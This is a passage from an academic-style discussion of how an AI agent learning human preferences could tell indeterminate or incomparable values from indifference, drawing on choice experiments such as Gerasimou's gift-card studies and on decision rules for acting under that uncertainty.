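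The agent can learn more by measuring how much a plan must improve before the person stops hesitating. Suppose the person notices when the repeal plan improves by 0.5. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are both acceptable readings of "liberty", the person may keep hesitating until the plan has improved by 9, which makes it as good as the services under $H_2$. A threshold could explain this only if the person were eighteen times worse at comparing unlike plans than like ones. That seems unlikely for a purely perceptual limit. It is more plausible in Flanigan and Si's model, where people with exact weights need a larger margin when there are strong reasons on both sides. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) offers some evidence that thresholds don't explain everything. In its experiment, about half of the subjects behaved as if their preferences were incomplete when they faced a gamble with unknown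 odds. Neither mistakes nor intransitive indifference, the coffee drinker's pattern, could explain their choices.

The test also can't show which kind of indeterminacy the agent has found. According to *The small improvement argument* (2008), the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the word "better". On Broome's account of vagueness, people would hesitate over a slightly improved option just as they would if the options were incomparable. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* considers versions with much larger improvements, which at first seem more promising as arguments for incomparability.

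Another test for equality is to offer a coin toss. Someone who finds two options equal should be happy to toss a coin, and many philosophers think that tossing one is inappropriate in a hard choice. Experiments by Reuter and Messerli, in *How Not to Characterize a Hard Choice*, challenge that claim, along with the claim that hard choices always involve a failure of transitivity. An agent therefore shouldn't take willingness to toss a coin as proof of equality. *Indifference or indecisiveness*, by Qiu and Ong, measures how much people would pay to have the choice randomised. An indifferent person gains nothing from randomising and so has no reason to pay for it, which makes payment a better sign of indecision than willingness to toss a coin for free.

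### Giving people time to reflect

If wrong answers are slips, people should make fewer of them when they have more time or better information. In the Boltzmann model, fewer slips correspond to a higher $\beta$, which moves the answers further from an even split unless the reward gap is zero. The agent can therefore ask a question, let people read and think, and ask it again. If the answers move away from an even split, the question probably had an answer for people to work out.

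In an experiment by Dohmen and Gerasimou, people chose from the same fifteen menus five times without feedback, and their choices became more consistent. In the last round, a single strict ranking of the lotteries could explain the choices of 57.5% of them, nearly twice as many as in the first round, and people also decided faster. They couldn't have improved on this measure just by repeating their earlier choices, because it depends on whether the fifteen choices within a round fit together. About a quarter of the participants were consistent across all 75 decisions, and about half of those treated at least two lotteries as equally good, so some of their apparent reversals were probably just different picks from a tie.

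But people can become more consistent without discovering what they wanted all along. They may have settled on a simple rule, such as going for the largest prize, or have committed to an option in the way Chang describes. The agent could check for this by varying what people read first. Suppose half the participants in the liberty case, chosen at random, read about intrusive officials first and the rest read about poverty first, and everyone eventually reads both. If there is one answer for reflection to find, the two groups should end up with similar splits. If 80% of one group and 30% of the other finally favour freedom from interference, the order made the difference, because different settled values can't explain such a gap between randomly chosen groups.

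This test can detect indeterminacy that repeated questions would miss, since each person in both groups might give the same answer every time they are asked. It can still mislead in both directions. People who share a bias may agree after reflection on a wrong answer, and what people read first may still influence them if they haven't thought for long enough.

### Two ways of not picking one

All the tests so far infer people's state of mind from a series of forced choices. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) instead changed the answers people could give. Participants in a laboratory at the University of St Andrews saw 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of gift cards worth £20, and could tick as many pairs as they liked. In a later analysis, Gerasimou added a group who could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

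At the end, the experimenter drew one menu at random for each person and paid them according to what they had done there.

| What the person did | Gift cards | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked everything | One pair at random | £2.40 |
| Ticked some pairs and now chooses one of them | The chosen pair | £2.40 |
| Ticked some pairs and now chooses a different one | The chosen pair | £1.20 |
| Postponed | Any pair, chosen now | £2.10 |

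Someone who is indifferent between all the pairs loses nothing by ticking them all. Someone with a favourite shouldn't tick them all, because they might get a pair they like less. Someone who can't compare the pairs can pay 30p to put off the decision.

Gerasimou then looked for the preferences that best explained each person's choices, using three models. In the first, the person has complete preferences and ticks the best options. In the other two, the person's preferences are incomplete. A permissive chooser ticks options that nothing else on the menu beats. A strict chooser ticks an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise postpones. When two pairs are both available, a strict chooser who is indifferent between them always ticks both or neither, while one who can't compare them never ticks either. Indifference is harder to tell from incomparability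 in a permissive chooser, because the same choices also fit someone who isn't indifferent between any two options and can't compare them.

A computer compared each person's decisions with every possible ordering of the six pairs and scored how far apart they were, with partial credit for ticking some of the right pairs. The table counts people whose closest ordering was within five decisions out of 50. Simulated random choosers never got closer than about fourteen decisions.

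| Best explanation | Had to tick something (138 people) | Could postpone (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | 61 | 30 |
| Incomplete preferences, permissive | 16 | 7 |
| Incomplete preferences, strict | 0 | 37 |
| None within five decisions | 61 | 61 |

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026), the most recent summary, reports totals across both groups of 33% for complete preferences and 22% for incomplete ones. Of the 37 strict choosers, 30 showed indifference between some pairs and an inability to compare others. The method can therefore distinguish indifference from an inability to compare within the same person, when that person is allowed to postpone choosing.

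People don't seem to have postponed out of laziness, because the option was at the bottom of the list and took about 13 seconds to choose on the largest menus, compared with 9 seconds to tick a single pair. But only one menu in 50 counted, so postponing cost an average of 0.6p, which can't have deterred many people.

Ticking every option is an imperfect sign of indifference. People ticked every option on 8.5% of menus when they had to tick something and on 6.9% when they could postpone choosing, which suggests that some undecided people tick everything when they have no better way to avoid a choice.

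The results are also less stable than the table suggests. Gerasimou split each person's decisions into two halves and repeated the analysis. In the group that could postpone, the same explanation was best in both halves and overall for only 15 of the 74 people. Another 17 went from incomplete preferences in the first half to complete preferences in the second, and 8 changed in the opposite direction. Twenty-five decisions may be too few to classify someone reliably, but many of the 17 had probably just not worked out yet which gift cards they liked. An agent that recorded their preferences as incomplete after 25 questions would have been wrong by the fiftieth.

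### Deciding when to stop

No finite series of answers can prove that a question has no correct answer, because an even split is always consistent with a small enough reward gap. If people are picking at random, an agent that starts from even odds needs about 11 answers on average to favour $H_0$ by 100 to 1 over a gap of 1. To favour it as strongly over a gap of 0.1, the agent needs about 920, and each further tenfold reduction in the gap requires a hundred times as many answers. An agent that mistakes such a small gap for no gap loses very little by picking either option. But if epistemicism is right, asking more questions won't help.

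The agent therefore has to act without being sure whether the question is indeterminate. It may declare the question indeterminate too early and give up on a preference it could have learned, or treat an arbitrary answer as the truth and make people's choice for them.

Suppose an agent is 58% sure that the liberty question has no correct answer and gives $H_1$ the remaining 42%. It can repeal the regulations, which is worth 10 under $H_1$, or choose the compromise, which is worth 4 under both hypotheses. If $H_1$ is correct, the compromise loses 6. If there is no correct answer, repealing the regulations has some cost $L$, because it treats one acceptable reading as the only one. With $p$ as the probability that there is no correct answer, the compromise is the better choice when

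$$pL > 6(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{6}{6+L}.$$

Under $H_2$, repeal is worth 3 less than the compromise. If the designers set $L$ at 3 for that reason, the agent should choose the compromise only if $p$ is above 67%, so this agent chooses repeal. If they set $L$ at 9, because they also object to an AI settling the matter on people's behalf, the threshold falls to 40% and the agent chooses the compromise. People's answers to the liberty question don't determine $L$. Similarly, Burone and Decancq (2026) argue in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* that any procedure that turns incomplete preferences into a complete ranking for policy has to make a substantive normative choice.

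There is direct evidence that forcing people to answer makes the answers worse. Only 5 of the 138 people who had to tick gift cards made perfectly consistent choices, compared with 17 of the 135 who could postpone. Postponing leaves fewer choices that could contradict each other, but Gerasimou found that this didn't account for the difference. People who had to tick something also favoured items nearer the top of the list, a pattern unrelated to the cards themselves. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), most people who postponed departed from the standard model mainly by hesitating, and the choices they did make were fairly consistent.

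Forced answers can also lead a group to choose an option that nobody prefers. In an example from Gerasimou, one resident would rather have trees than a playground and two others are indifferent. If each must name one project and the indifferent residents pick at random, there is a one in four chance that both will name the playground and it will win by two votes to one.

However, many people in these experiments became more consistent with practice, so an early conclusion that a question has no correct answer will often be premature. This mistake does little harm if the agent can take a reversible option and ask again later. If the agent can't wait, like Wang's self-driving car, its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do when people's values don't determine an answer.
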